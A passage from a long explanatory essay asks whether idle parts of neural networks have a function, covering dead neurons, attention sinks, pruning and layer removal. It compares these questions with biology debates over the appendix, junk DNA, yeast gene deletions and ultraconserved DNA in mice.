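The method worked on networks with five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800. It removed about 20 per cent of the neurons and 40 per cent of the connections in digit-reading networks trained with a penalty that did not reduce accuracy, and up to 56 per cent of the connections in networks that classified small colour photographs.

Some of the connections it removed were among the largest 1 per cent in the network. Someone who deleted the smallest weights first would have kept them until almost everything else was gone. As in Llama-7B, a connection's size was a poor guide to its importance.

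Serra and colleagues also tried a shortcut, assuming that a neuron's state was fixed if it stayed on, or stayed off, for every training picture. About 32 per cent of neurons in the digit networks met this condition, and only about 1 per cent of those changed state on a separate set of test pictures. But the test pictures were much like the training ones, so this result is weak evidence of how often the shortcut would fail on unusual pictures.

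Two layers of 800 neurons are tiny by current standards, and the researchers said their method doesn't work on very large networks. Tools for proving facts about networks have since improved, and their developers compare them in a regular competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). These tools mostly prove that small changes to an input can't change a network's answer. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) extends this kind of proof to transformers, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) covers dividing the work among many processors. Nobody seems to have used these tools to find every inactive neuron in a large language model.

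### Components that are never exactly off

Many current language models don't use ReLU neurons. One common alternative, SiLU, multiplies the total t by 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), so it gives a small negative output where ReLU would give zero. If the neuron with a bias of −40 used SiLU, its total would still never exceed −8, and its output would always lie between −0.0027 and 0. A researcher could therefore prove only that the neuron does very little.

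Many models also leave out the biases and the shifts. Without them, a neuron's total is positive for half of all possible directions, so we can never prove from the length limit that the neuron is inactive. Attention heads have no off state, because the proportions in which a head mixes information always add up to one. A head contributes nothing only if the information it copies, or the weights that carry its output, cancel to zero.

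People who look for dead neurons in these models therefore have to choose a threshold. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) examined models trained with Muon, a recent method for updating weights. It counted a neuron as dead if its activation was below 5 per cent of the median for its layer and its share of the training signal was below 1 per cent of the average. By this standard, about 5,600 of the 524,288 neurons in Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion weights, were dead, as were 28 per cent of those in the first layer of a larger model, Laguna-XS.2. The dead neurons were almost all the same whether the text was ordinary prose, computer code or mathematics.

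So many neurons are unlikely to have been specialised for a kind of text the researchers didn't try. But their criteria show that a neuron is quiet and that training would hardly change it, which isn't quite proof that the model doesn't use it. Dewulf and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron with a stable, useful role can be hard to tell from a dead one. Ablating the whole group would test this more directly.

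### Estimating what a weight contributes

When a proof is out of reach, a researcher can estimate how much a deletion would cost. The best-known early method is from Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, published in 1990. They had a network that read handwritten digits and wanted to know which of its roughly 2,600 weights they could delete. Deleting each one in turn and measuring the loss would have taken too long, so they predicted the increase from the formula

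½hu²

where u is the weight and h is the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly its slope changes as the weight changes.

Suppose one weight is 0.2 and has a curvature of 3. Deleting it should raise the loss by ½ × 3 × 0.04 = 0.06. A larger weight, 0.5, has a curvature of only 0.1, so deleting it should raise the loss by 0.0125, about a fifth as much.

The formula comes from a standard approximation. If a weight changes by a small amount δ, the loss changes by about

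gδ + ½hδ²

plus smaller terms, where g is the slope of the loss. Deleting the weight means changing it by −u. Le Cun and colleagues assumed that training had reached a minimum, where the slope is zero, so the first term disappears. They also assumed that the loss follows a simple curve all the way from the weight's current value to zero, so that they could ignore the smaller terms. Finally, they assumed that the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of the costs of deleting each one alone.

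When weights offset one another, the increase in loss from deleting several of them can differ from the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. Suppose the loss is (a + b − 1)², with a = 3 and b = −2, so the loss is zero. Deleting a raises the loss to 9, and deleting b raises it to 4, as the formula predicts. These increases sum to 13, but deleting both weights raises the loss only to 1.

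In the digit network, the predictions were good until the researchers had deleted about 800 weights, or 30 per cent. After that, the real loss rose faster than predicted. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, accounted for interactions between weights. They reported that both *Optimal Brain Damage* and deletion by size "often remove the wrong weights".

Le Cun and colleagues also used their estimates to look for larger groups of weights to remove. They removed the whole second-to-last layer of an earlier digit network. The network's average error on the training digits rose tenfold, but it misclassified fewer test digits than before.

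### Putting idle neurons back to use

All these proofs and estimates apply to a network whose weights are fixed. If training continues, a neuron that did nothing may become useful.

In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues studied networks that learn by trial and error, many of them by playing Atari video games. They scored each neuron by dividing its average activation by the average for its layer, and called it dormant if the score was at or below a chosen threshold. With the threshold at zero, the number of dormant neurons rose steadily during training, and most of them stayed dormant. When the researchers deleted the dormant neurons, the network played as well as before.

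The researchers also tried resetting dormant neurons instead of deleting them. At regular intervals, they gave each one new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero. The reset changed the network's output little or not at all, but later training could adjust the new weights. Across 17 games, networks with these resets scored better than networks without them. When they reset random neurons or the most active ones instead, performance fell sharply.

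This doesn't show that the dormant neurons had been doing something. The deletion test was a fair test of the network as it stood. The researchers had also replaced the old incoming weights, so the neurons came back into use without recovering an old function. But deleting idle neurons to save space may make the network worse at learning anything new. When Sokar and colleagues gave a network with many dormant neurons a new target to learn, it did worse than a network that started from random weights.

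Dormant neurons seem to build up when the target of training keeps changing, as it does when a program learns from its own improving estimates. Sokar and colleagues tested this with an image classifier. The number of dormant neurons fell when the labels stayed fixed and jumped each time the researchers shuffled them. They also mention cells in the adult mammalian brain that start out dormant before birth and mature with age, the reverse of what happens in these networks.

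Later researchers have qualified the result. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that whether a neuron counts as dormant depends on the inputs chosen. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that resets based on activation work less well in newer kinds of network, where a neuron's activation is a poor guide to how much it can still learn. Some neurons are dead before training starts, and these aren't vestigial because they have never done anything. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) reports that subtracting the average from a layer's inputs prevents most such cases.

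Preventing dead neurons doesn't always improve a network. Dewulf and colleagues trained language models with 1.1 billion weights using several update methods. Aurora, their own method, prevented dead neurons and averaged 57.2 per cent on the tests, against 56.0 for Muon. But another method that also prevented them scored only 55.5, so most of Aurora's advantage probably came from something else.

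A ReLU neuron that never fires on the training data gets no gradient from the task, but it can still start firing again. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) notes that earlier parts of the network keep changing, which changes the neuron's inputs. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) uses a penalty that acts directly on the weights and can move an idle neuron back into the range where it fires. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that shrinking the weights of dead neurons during training and adding random noise to them left almost no dead neurons.

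The neuron with a bias of −40 would be harder to revive, because no change to the earlier layers can make the normalised vector longer than 64. But the other neurons in the layer share its gains and shifts, so training can still change these through them. If every gain rose by a third, the length of the folded weights would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 and the largest possible weighted sum from 32 to about 43, so a bias of −40 would no longer guarantee that the neuron stays off.

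## What counts as a function

Even if researchers tested every part of a network under every condition, they could still disagree about which parts have a function, because "function" can mean either what a part contributes now or why it exists.

### Two accounts of the appendix

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that a part's function is its contribution to whichever ability of the whole system is being explained. Philosophers call this the part's causal-role function. To explain how the body digests food, for example, a physiologist divides the job into simpler ones and says which part does each.

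On Cummins's account, if the appendix shelters useful bacteria, then storing them is its function relative to the body's ability to recover from diarrhoea. But people can also die of appendicitis, and relative to that outcome the function of the appendix is to become blocked and burst. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, accepts that the account produces such odd results. A lump of dirt stuck in a pipe, for example, can have the causal-role function of a valve. On this account, calling an organ functionless is incomplete unless the claim specifies an ability, and Wiedersheim never specified one.

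Larry Wright argued in 1973 that a thing's function is an effect that also explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the idea, and in biology it came to mean that an organ's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, called its selected-effect function. An appendix can burst, but natural selection did not favour it for bursting, so bursting is not a function in this sense.

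Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, say that the appendix evolved because it housed bacteria that break down cellulose, the tough material in plants, and that humans no longer need this help. Heather Smith's comparisons of mammals make this history less certain. But if it is right, and any past benefit counts as a function, then the human appendix still has the function of digesting cellulose, which seems wrong.

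Griffiths therefore counts only recent selection. He asks how long a useless part would take to shrink noticeably, given how often mutations affect it and how large the population is. A part is a vestige relative to a certain job if, for at least that long, doing that job has not helped its owners survive or reproduce. The human pineal gland is a vestige relative to detecting light, regardless of what its melatonin does. Unlike Wiedersheim's vestigial organs, a vestige in this sense need not have shrunk, because the mutations that would shrink it may by chance never have occurred.

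Schwartz, in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, objects that a useful organ may not have undergone recent selection for its function, perhaps because nobody was born without the organ and there was no variation for selection to act on. Griffiths partly anticipated this by including selection that would have happened if mutations had appeared at the expected rate. Schwartz prefers to ask whether the organ has continued to be useful.

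### How much of the human genome has a function?

Geneticists argued publicly over these two meanings after 2012. ENCODE (the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements), a large research consortium, had searched 147 types of human cell for places where cells copy DNA into a related molecule, RNA, where proteins attach to the DNA, and where its packaging carries certain chemical marks. In *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2012), the consortium reported at least one such sign of biochemical activity, in at least one type of cell, for 80.4 per cent of the genome. It said it could "assign biochemical functions for 80% of the genome", and a news article in *Science* called the result a eulogy for junk DNA.

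In 2013 Dan Graur and colleagues, and separately Ford Doolittle, replied that activity is not function. Proteins sometimes stick to DNA by accident, and cells copy some of it to no purpose. Doolittle and Brunet (2017) added in *On causal roles and selected effects* that although working genes show these signs of activity, it doesn't follow that everything showing them is a working gene. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* compares treating activity as function to saying that a pedestrian hit by a car has the function of denting the bonnet.

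The critics wanted evidence of selection. When the exact sequence of a stretch of DNA matters, people with harmful mutations in it tend to leave fewer descendants, so the sequence evolves unusually slowly. Biologists call such DNA constrained. Kellis, Wold and colleagues compared the estimates on behalf of ENCODE's scientists in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (2014). In 2023 the Zoonomia project added an estimate from the genomes of 240 mammals.

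| What researchers counted | Share of the human genome |
|---|---|
| Any biochemical event in ENCODE's 2012 survey | 80.4 per cent |
| DNA that cells copy into RNA | More than 75 per cent |
| Chemical marks typical of the switches that control genes | About 20 per cent |
| Constraint across mammals, older estimate | 5 per cent |
| Constraint, with several corrections (Kellis and colleagues) | 12 to 15 per cent |
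| Constraint across 240 mammals (Zoonomia) | At least 10.7 per cent |
| DNA that codes for proteins | About 1.5 per cent |

*Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020) gives a range of 3 to 15 per cent for the share of the human genome under constraint. Doolittle and Brunet think that the sequence of perhaps 90 per cent of human DNA contributes nothing to survival or reproduction. They point out that a pufferfish has about as many protein-coding genes as a person but only an eighth as much DNA.

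Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, answered that the low estimates are circular. Biologists judge whether a sequence has changed slowly by comparing it with DNA that changes freely, usually old repeated sequences that they assume do nothing. If some of these repeats do have a function, the comparison makes constraint look rarer than it is. This worry is reasonable and also applies to the Zoonomia figure, but the error would have to be very large for the true figure to be 80 per cent rather than 11.

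Kellis and colleagues conceded that biochemical activity doesn't prove function. For example, one protein that switches on genes in developing red blood cells also attaches to many places in the genome where it has no detectable effect. They added that a lack of constraint doesn't prove a lack of function, much as Scadding might have. ENCODE's language later became more careful. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* requires biochemical activities to have "mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation", and *Perspectives on ENCODE* calls the switches it lists "candidate" elements.

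Much of this dispute was over the word "function", because the 80 per cent and 11 per cent figures measure different things. How much DNA a person could lose without harm is a question of fact, but neither figure measures it. Some DNA might matter only for its bulk, not its sequence, and a measure of constraint would miss it.

### What training could select for

People who study neural networks can make the mistake ENCODE's critics complained of, which is treating activity as proof of function. For example, a neuron may activate on French text. To show that it has a causal-role function in predicting French, a researcher would have to ablate it and see the predictions get worse. To show that it has a selected-effect function, she would also need evidence that training produced or kept the neuron because it helped predict French.

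Training may not select anything. In natural selection, variants compete and the successful ones leave more copies. Under Millikan's definition, a thing has a function only if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function, but gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a single network.

Griffiths's account of tools fits better. He counts it as selection when a designer imagines several shapes and picks one, even if the designer never makes the others. Gradient descent also compares the network with unbuilt versions that have slightly different weights.

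Training moves all the weights at once, but their contributions can still be told apart. In the simplest version, each step changes a weight by −ηg, where g is its gradient and η is the learning rate. The loss then falls by about

η(g₁² + g₂² + g₃² + …)

with one term for each weight. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and two weights have gradients of 3 and 1. The loss falls by about 0.1, and the weight with the larger gradient accounts for 0.09 of that. This works only for small steps, because every gradient depends on the current values of the other weights.

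When a network is trained on a single objective, every weight has the same ultimate selected effect, which is to lower the loss. Pointing this out is as uninformative as saying that every organ helps an animal survive and reproduce. A useful account of a component's function has to include which text it lowers the loss on, and how. A researcher could start by calculating an attention head's gradients separately for French, English and computer code at several checkpoints.

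Selected effects are also less reassuring in networks than in organisms, because gradient descent responds only to the effects of slight changes. If weakening a component a little would raise the loss but removing it would lower the loss, training will keep the component. Natural selection can get stuck in a similar way, but a single mutation sometimes disables a whole gene.

Griffiths's definition of a vestige applies quite well to neural networks. A component would be a vestige relative to an old function if training had stopped maintaining it for that function long enough for weight decay to shrink it noticeably. The induction heads that kept copying labels after in-context learning faded could be vestiges relative to their old function while still having a new one. Schwartz's problem still applies to weights exempt from decay, since they would survive whether or not they were useful.

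### Heads that contribute almost nothing

Some attention heads put nearly all their weight on the first token of a text and add almost nothing to the running sum. Do these heads have a function?

A head converts the tokens' scores, s, into proportions with a formula called softmax:

proportion for token j = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Each token also has a value vector, which holds the information the head would copy from it. The head's output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these proportions. Since the proportions must add up to one, the head can't give every token zero weight.

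Trained models avoid this by using the first token, often a fixed marker that developers put at the start of every text. The head gives it a high score, but its value vector is close to zero. Suppose the first token scores 10 and 99 others score 0. The first token gets 99.6 per cent of the weight, because e¹⁰ is about 22,026. If its value vector has length 0.1 and the others have length 1, the output can be no longer than about 0.10. Researchers call a first token used this way an attention sink.

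*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) confirms that the first token's value vectors are unusually small. A head could also produce nothing by spreading its weight over values that cancel out, but *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports that a single head trained to suppress its output on some inputs formed a sink instead. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) traces this explanation to research on compressing models, which described sinks as a way for heads to do nothing.

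*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of the model Gemma 7B that responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head puts its attention weight on the first token. Anyone who tested it only on text without apostrophes would see it do almost nothing.

The pattern is very common. Barbero and colleagues found that 46 per cent of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B put an average of at least 80 per cent of their attention on the first token. In the family's largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, 78 per cent of heads did.

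### How many heads can a model do without?

A head that puts most of its weight on the first token may still matter, because the rest of its weight can carry information. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 14 models answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. For each input, they scored every head and set the output of the apparently inactive ones to zero. On average, they could zero out 12.2 per cent of heads while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. The figure ranged from 5.8 to 20.6 per cent across models.

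Attention weight on the first token was a poor guide, identifying only 4.6 per cent of heads that could safely be silenced. The size of a head's output relative to others in its layer was usually a better guide. In Llama 3.1 8B, nearly half the heads had strong sinks in Barbero's test, but the group could silence only about 9 per cent when it chose heads by their weight on the first token. The two groups used different texts, but the gap is large.

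The 12.2 per cent is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the best of eleven scoring methods for each model after seeing the exam results. They also chose which heads to silence separately for each input, so a head silenced on one question might have been active on the next. The figure therefore doesn't show that a developer could permanently delete that many heads.

Removing heads one at a time gives mixed results. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing heads with strong sinks had little effect on MMLU scores in three recent models. But *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which covers models that handle several kinds of input, reports that removing heads with similarly strong sinks could improve or harm performance.

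### Is doing nothing useful?

Barbero and colleagues think sinks protect a model from over-mixing. After many layers of blending, the vectors for different words can become too alike. A head that puts its weight on the first token blends very little.

To test this, they changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the effect spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they left out the opening marker. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Those trained on 128 tokens at a time formed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts formed many. This fits their explanation, but an off switch would also be more useful in longer texts, because they contain more tokens that are irrelevant to any particular head.

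Their most dramatic result is weaker evidence than it looks. When they trained a model with the marker always in first position and then removed the marker, the sinks vanished and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. But the model had never seen text without the marker, so the unfamiliar input may have caused much of the increase.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave attention heads another way to produce almost no output. They added a gate that multiplies each number in a head's output by a value between 0 and 1, computed from the current token. In a model with 15 billion weights, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 6.03 to 5.76.

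The model worked without sinks, then, but its gates still kept the heads quiet much of the time, with an average value of only 0.12. When Qiu and colleagues used a gate that could never go below 0.5, the first token's share of attention rose back to 45.1 per cent. This is the best evidence here that sinks serve as off switches. The restricted gate still lowered perplexity to 5.90, about half the improvement from the unrestricted gate, so gates must also help in some other way. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that ordinary softmax attention has to form sinks for certain tasks in which the model must respond only to a trigger.

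Doing nothing can therefore be part of a function, just as a smoke alarm has to stay silent when there is no smoke. Whether a researcher notices this depends on the experiment. If she sets the apostrophe head's output to zero on text without apostrophes, little should change, because the output was already tiny. She could instead exclude the first token and share its attention weight among the others. In the example with 100 tokens, the output could then have a length of up to 1, about ten times its previous limit. If the network performed worse as a result, that would show that it depends on the head's output staying small, but not that training created the sink for that reason.

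### Two verdicts on one head

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in the sixteenth layer of Llama 2 7B that puts its attention weight on the first token for Wikipedia text but not for GitHub code. According to Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, zeroing a head that is dormant on Wikipedia text doesn't change the loss on that text.

On the causal-role account, the head has no function in predicting Wikipedia articles but may well have one in predicting code. Both claims can be true because they concern different abilities. To test them, researchers need to ablate the head on each kind of text and state how they measure harm, but they don't need to know how the head came about.

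On the selected-effect account, the head's function doesn't depend on the text the model is processing. If training kept the head because it helped with code, then helping with code is its function even when the model is processing Wikipedia. If training continued without any code, the head could eventually become a vestige relative to that function. It might still help with code if decay had not yet destroyed it, and ablating it would then show a causal role that training no longer maintained.

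To establish a selected effect, a researcher would need to know what the head did during training and whether its effect on code supplied the gradients that preserved it. She could also train similar models on data without code and see whether such a head still formed. Meta released the final weights of Llama 2 but not its training data or checkpoints, so outsiders can ablate the head but can't trace its history. OLMo's developers publish its training data and checkpoints as well, so outsiders could ablate a head in that model and also trace its history.

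## Whether the part was tested under enough conditions

The Llama 2 head would seem inert to a researcher who tested it only on Wikipedia articles. She would have to decide how many kinds of text to try before calling a head inert. Biologists faced a similar problem when they deleted almost every gene of baker's yeast, one at a time, and most of the resulting strains grew well.

### Yeast strains that each lack one gene

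A group of laboratories finished the collection of strains in 2002. *The Yeast Deletion Collection* (Giaever and Nislow, 2014) describes how researchers use it. In each strain, a short stretch of DNA replaces the missing gene and identifies the strain like a barcode. Researchers mix thousands of strains in one culture, let them grow and measure how common each barcode has become. A strain that needs its missing gene grows slowly, so its barcode becomes rare.

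In a rich broth, yeast could not live without 18.7 per cent of the 5,916 genes examined, and 15 per cent of the strains that survived grew slowly. Deleting any one of the remaining genes, about 69 per cent of the total, had no visible effect on growth.

In *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* (2008), Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues then grew the strains under stress, mostly by adding drugs or other chemicals. In 1,144 experiments, 97 per cent of the deletions affected growth at least once. They concluded that nearly every gene is needed for the best possible growth under some condition.

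The 1,144 experiments tested each gene under fewer than 1,144 different conditions. *Systematic analysis of genome-wide fitness data in yeast reveals novel gene function* (Hillenmeyer, Ericson and colleagues, 2010) reports "over 400" distinct treatments. Most of these yeast cells carry two copies of every gene. Of the experiments, 726 used strains that lacked one copy of a gene and 418 used strains that lacked both.

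In ordinary broth, 97 per cent of strains missing one copy of a gene grow at the normal rate. A drug that blocks the gene's protein can reveal a need for the missing copy, because a cell with only one copy may already make less of the protein, and the drug can then leave it with too little.

The 97 per cent is more impressive if a growth defect had to be large to count. Researchers usually set this cutoff with a P-value, the probability that a strain with no real defect would grow so poorly by chance. The 2010 paper used a threshold of 0.01 in its search for groups of genes that yeast needed in particular conditions. *Asymmetric relationships between proteins shape genome evolution*, which reuses some of the 2008 data, sets a stricter threshold of 0.001.

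A gene that does nothing, tested in 418 independent experiments with a significance threshold of 0.01, would still appear to have an effect in at least one of them 98.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁴¹⁸). With a threshold of 0.001, the figure would be 34 per cent. The 97 per cent result may have used a different threshold, but these examples show that such a figure can't by itself prove that nearly every gene does something.

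Still, a real effect may be hard to find because it appears under few conditions. *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* (Turco, Chang and colleagues, 2023) combined 14,495 published screens, each of which tested at least 1,000 strains for growth or some other trait. Deleting the median gene had a strong effect in only 0.6 per cent of the screens. If each screen had an independent 0.6 per cent chance of revealing the gene's effect, a researcher would need about 500 screens for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

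### Mice without some of their most conserved DNA

Testing a part under more conditions doesn't help if the researcher measures the wrong thing. The human genome contains 481 "ultraconserved" stretches of at least 200 DNA letters that are identical in humans, mice and rats. Biologists took this as a sign that the stretches do something important.

In *Deletion of Ultraconserved Elements Yields Viable Mice*, Ahituv, Zhu and colleagues (2007) deleted four ultraconserved elements, one in each line of mice. To have a good chance of seeing harm, they chose elements that could switch on genes in mouse embryos and that lay near genes whose loss is known to cause serious defects. But all four lines lived, bred and grew normally.

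The researchers weighed the mice, ran 16 blood tests and examined the organs that the neighbouring genes affect. They found nothing clearly wrong. In one line, 2 of about 100 mice had only one kidney, compared with none of 30 normal littermates. This is very weak evidence of a difference, because if 2 per cent of normal mice also had only one kidney, a sample of 30 would include none about 55 per cent of the time.

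Some of the other tests were small too. The researchers followed eight males and eight females from each line for 25 weeks, and sent two of each sex for a general tissue examination. They concluded only that the deleted DNA was not crucial for survival, and warned that harm might appear outside the laboratory or over a longer time.

In 2018 members of the same laboratory published *Ultraconserved Enhancers Are Required for Normal Development* (Dickel, Ypsilanti and colleagues). They deleted ultraconserved stretches near *Arx*, a gene that the developing brain needs. One of the four earlier deletions had also been close to this gene. The new mice, which lacked one or two stretches, again lived and bred, but nearly every line had something wrong with its brain or its growth.

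Elnitski and Ovcharenko (2018), in *The hypothesis of ultraconserved enhancer dispensability overturned*, report that some mice weighed up to 15 per cent less than normal during development. Some had 62 per cent fewer of the neurons that make the signalling chemical acetylcholine, and others had an abnormal structure in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. *Further Delineation of Duplications of ARX Locus Detected in Male Patients* reports that deleting one stretch of DNA changed the numbers of certain neurons, deleting another changed the hippocampus, and deleting a third reduced body weight.

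Ahituv and colleagues had also examined the brains of their mice with the deletion near *Arx* and saw nothing abnormal. A brain can look normal even when it has far fewer neurons of one type than usual, so the shortage can be missed unless someone counts them. According to Berkeley Lab's *The Paradox of Ultraconserved Enhancers* (2021), the later researchers chose where to look based on what they knew about where each stretch of DNA is normally active.

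This still doesn't explain why the stretches are identical in three species. The usual suggestion is that defects too mild to harm a laboratory mouse would reduce its chances of surviving and reproducing in the wild. That is plausible, since a laboratory mouse gets food and shelter even if its hippocampus is defective, but none of these experiments tested the mice outdoors.

Researchers studying a neural network can follow the same strategy. If an attention head is active mainly on French legal documents, they can remove it and measure the network's predictions on those documents. But a dead neuron has no recorded activity that they could use to choose which inputs to test.

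### Neurons that stayed silent for 20 million tokens

Voita and colleagues looked for dead neurons in OPT, a family of language models from Meta that use ReLU neurons. They ran more than 20 million tokens through the models, from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit, computer code, mathematics exercises, court documents, medical abstracts and European Parliament proceedings. In some layers of the largest model they tested, which has 66 billion weights, more than 70 per cent of the neurons never fired.

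These neurons were all in the first half of the model. The researchers suggested that early layers detect simple patterns, such as particular words, and that a large model has enough neurons for some of these patterns to have their own. They found 5,351 neurons in the largest model that respond to only a few tokens, including one that responds to "weather" and its variants. That neuron would appear dead if someone tested it only on text without those words.

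Voita and colleagues allowed that the silent neurons might detect rarer patterns. They found that the layers with the most silent neurons were those in which the other neurons fired least often. We would expect this if some of the silent neurons do fire, but even more rarely than the others. The finding is also consistent with all of them being permanently dead.

We can calculate how rare the firings would have to be. Suppose a neuron fires on each token with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it stays silent for n tokens is

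(1 − p)ⁿ

which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. We want the largest p for which this chance is still at least 5 per cent. Setting e⁻ⁿᵖ to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or almost exactly 3, so the limit is

p = 3 / n

With 20 million tokens, p could be as high as 1.5 in 10 million. At that rate, a neuron would fire about 27,000 times in 180 billion tokens, which is the size usually given for OPT's training collection and about 9,000 times the size of the test. A neuron could therefore have fired often enough during training to acquire a function and still never have fired during the test.

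The limit applies to a single neuron, but we can infer slightly more from a whole layer. If every neuron in a layer fired at the limiting rate, 5 per cent would have stayed silent, not the observed 70 per cent. For 70 per cent to stay silent at one shared rate, that rate would have to be about 1.8 in 100 million, or some 3,200 firings in 180 billion tokens. Real neurons don't share one rate, though. Many of the silent ones could be permanently dead while others fire thousands of times, and we can't separate these groups using the count of silent neurons.

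The assumption that tokens are independent makes the limit look stronger than it is. A neuron that responds to the names of Welsh villages might fire forty times in one article and never in the next thousand. The strength of the test for such a neuron depends on how many different documents the researcher tried. If the documents averaged 1,000 tokens, 20 million tokens would cover only 20,000 documents. By the same formula, the neuron could still fire in up to 3 of every 20,000 documents, or 27,000 documents in a collection of 180 million. At forty firings per document, that is more than a million firings.

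Voita and colleagues also found neurons that fire only at certain positions in a text, a few of them only near the beginning. Counting tokens is misleading for these neurons too. If each text is 2,048 tokens long, a neuron that responds only to an unusual opening word has fewer than 10,000 chances to fire in 20 million tokens.

The calculation also assumes that the test text resembles the text we care about. If the sample contained no Finnish poetry, for example, the calculation sets no limit on how often a neuron would fire on it. More tokens of the same kind would not help, and a smaller sample of more varied text might be more informative. For some neurons, such as the one with a bias of −40 described earlier, we can prove from the weights that they never fire on any text, without needing a sample.

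Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, show that a neuron that is inactive for one input can be active for others. They gave the model BLOOMZ-7B the same input in ten languages and noted which neurons were inactive in all ten. On a test of factual knowledge, fewer than 10 per cent of these neurons stayed inactive for every item, so the researchers advised caution in pruning.

They looked only at the last token of each input, and they called a neuron inactive if its output was zero or negative. A negative output still changes the running sum, so these neurons were not silent in the way OPT's were. The result is a good reason not to judge a neuron by testing it on one question, even in ten languages, but it doesn't show how many of OPT's silent neurons would eventually fire.

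### Removing whole layers

In 2024 Andrey Gromov and colleagues reported that some language models could lose nearly half their layers and still do almost as well on multiple-choice questions. They removed the block of consecutive layers that changed the direction of the running vector least, then briefly trained the shortened model to compensate for the missing layers. Llama 2 models kept most of their accuracy until roughly half their layers were removed, when it dropped suddenly to about the level of guessing. The accuracy of Qwen models dropped after they lost about a fifth of their layers.

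The deeper layers of these models evidently contributed something that the exam did not test. As the same researchers removed more layers, the repaired models became steadily worse at predicting ordinary text, even while their exam scores held up.

A model only has to give the right letter a higher probability than three others to answer a multiple-choice question, but it may need dozens of correct steps to solve a problem in writing. Suppose a solution takes 50 independent steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will solve 61 per cent of the problems. If removing a layer lowers its accuracy on each step to 97 per cent, it will solve only 22 per cent, though a test with one step would show a drop of just two percentage points.

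*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing a layer can damage specific abilities, rather than just making the model slightly less reliable at everything. When the researchers removed single layers from Qwen and Llama models, the models often failed at simple calculations. The worst layers to remove were deep in Qwen and near the middle in Llama. The researchers mostly left the first layer out of these comparisons because removing it gave such poor results.

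The researchers wanted to know whether the models could still do arithmetic but made mistakes when writing long answers, so they gave them simple sums and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle still substantially lowered both accuracy and the probability of the correct token. The layers that mattered for these sums also tended to matter for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. An important part of the harm on word problems therefore probably came from bad arithmetic, which a multiple-choice exam with few calculations could easily have missed.

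The kind of damage also depends on what is removed. Deleting scattered weights hurt DeepSeek-R1's memory for facts more than its reasoning. Someone who therefore checked only memory for facts in a model with missing layers would be testing the wrong ability.

It is unclear whether further training would repair the arithmetic. Gromov's brief retraining clearly helped the shortened models predict text, but recovering an exam score is much easier than recovering every calculation that a missing layer performed. Even a complete recovery through retraining after pruning wouldn't show that the removed layer had done nothing.

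### Harm that an average conceals

Overall accuracy can hide worse performance on a few pictures, just as average loss can hide worse performance on rare tokens. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues pruned the smallest weights from image classifiers. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to distinguish its effects from ordinary differences between training runs. Moderate pruning changed overall accuracy very little, but accuracy fell far more on some classes of picture than on others, and rose on a few.

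The harm was also concentrated in particular images. The images on which pruned and unpruned networks tended to disagree often were unusual examples of their class, contained several objects, or had doubtful labels. Pruned networks were also more sensitive to blur, noise and other image defects.

The usual test set for ImageNet has 1,000 classes with 50 pictures in each. If a network's accuracy on one class falls from 80 to 40 per cent, it misclassifies 20 more pictures out of 50,000, and its overall accuracy falls by 0.04 percentage points. A small improvement on other classes would cancel that fall, but someone who needed the network to recognise that one class would still notice the difference.

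The results from Hooker's group show that nearly unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that the deleted weights, taken together, did nothing. But because the group deleted weights in bulk, as Yin and colleagues did, we can't conclude that each weight had been helping with some rare kind of picture.

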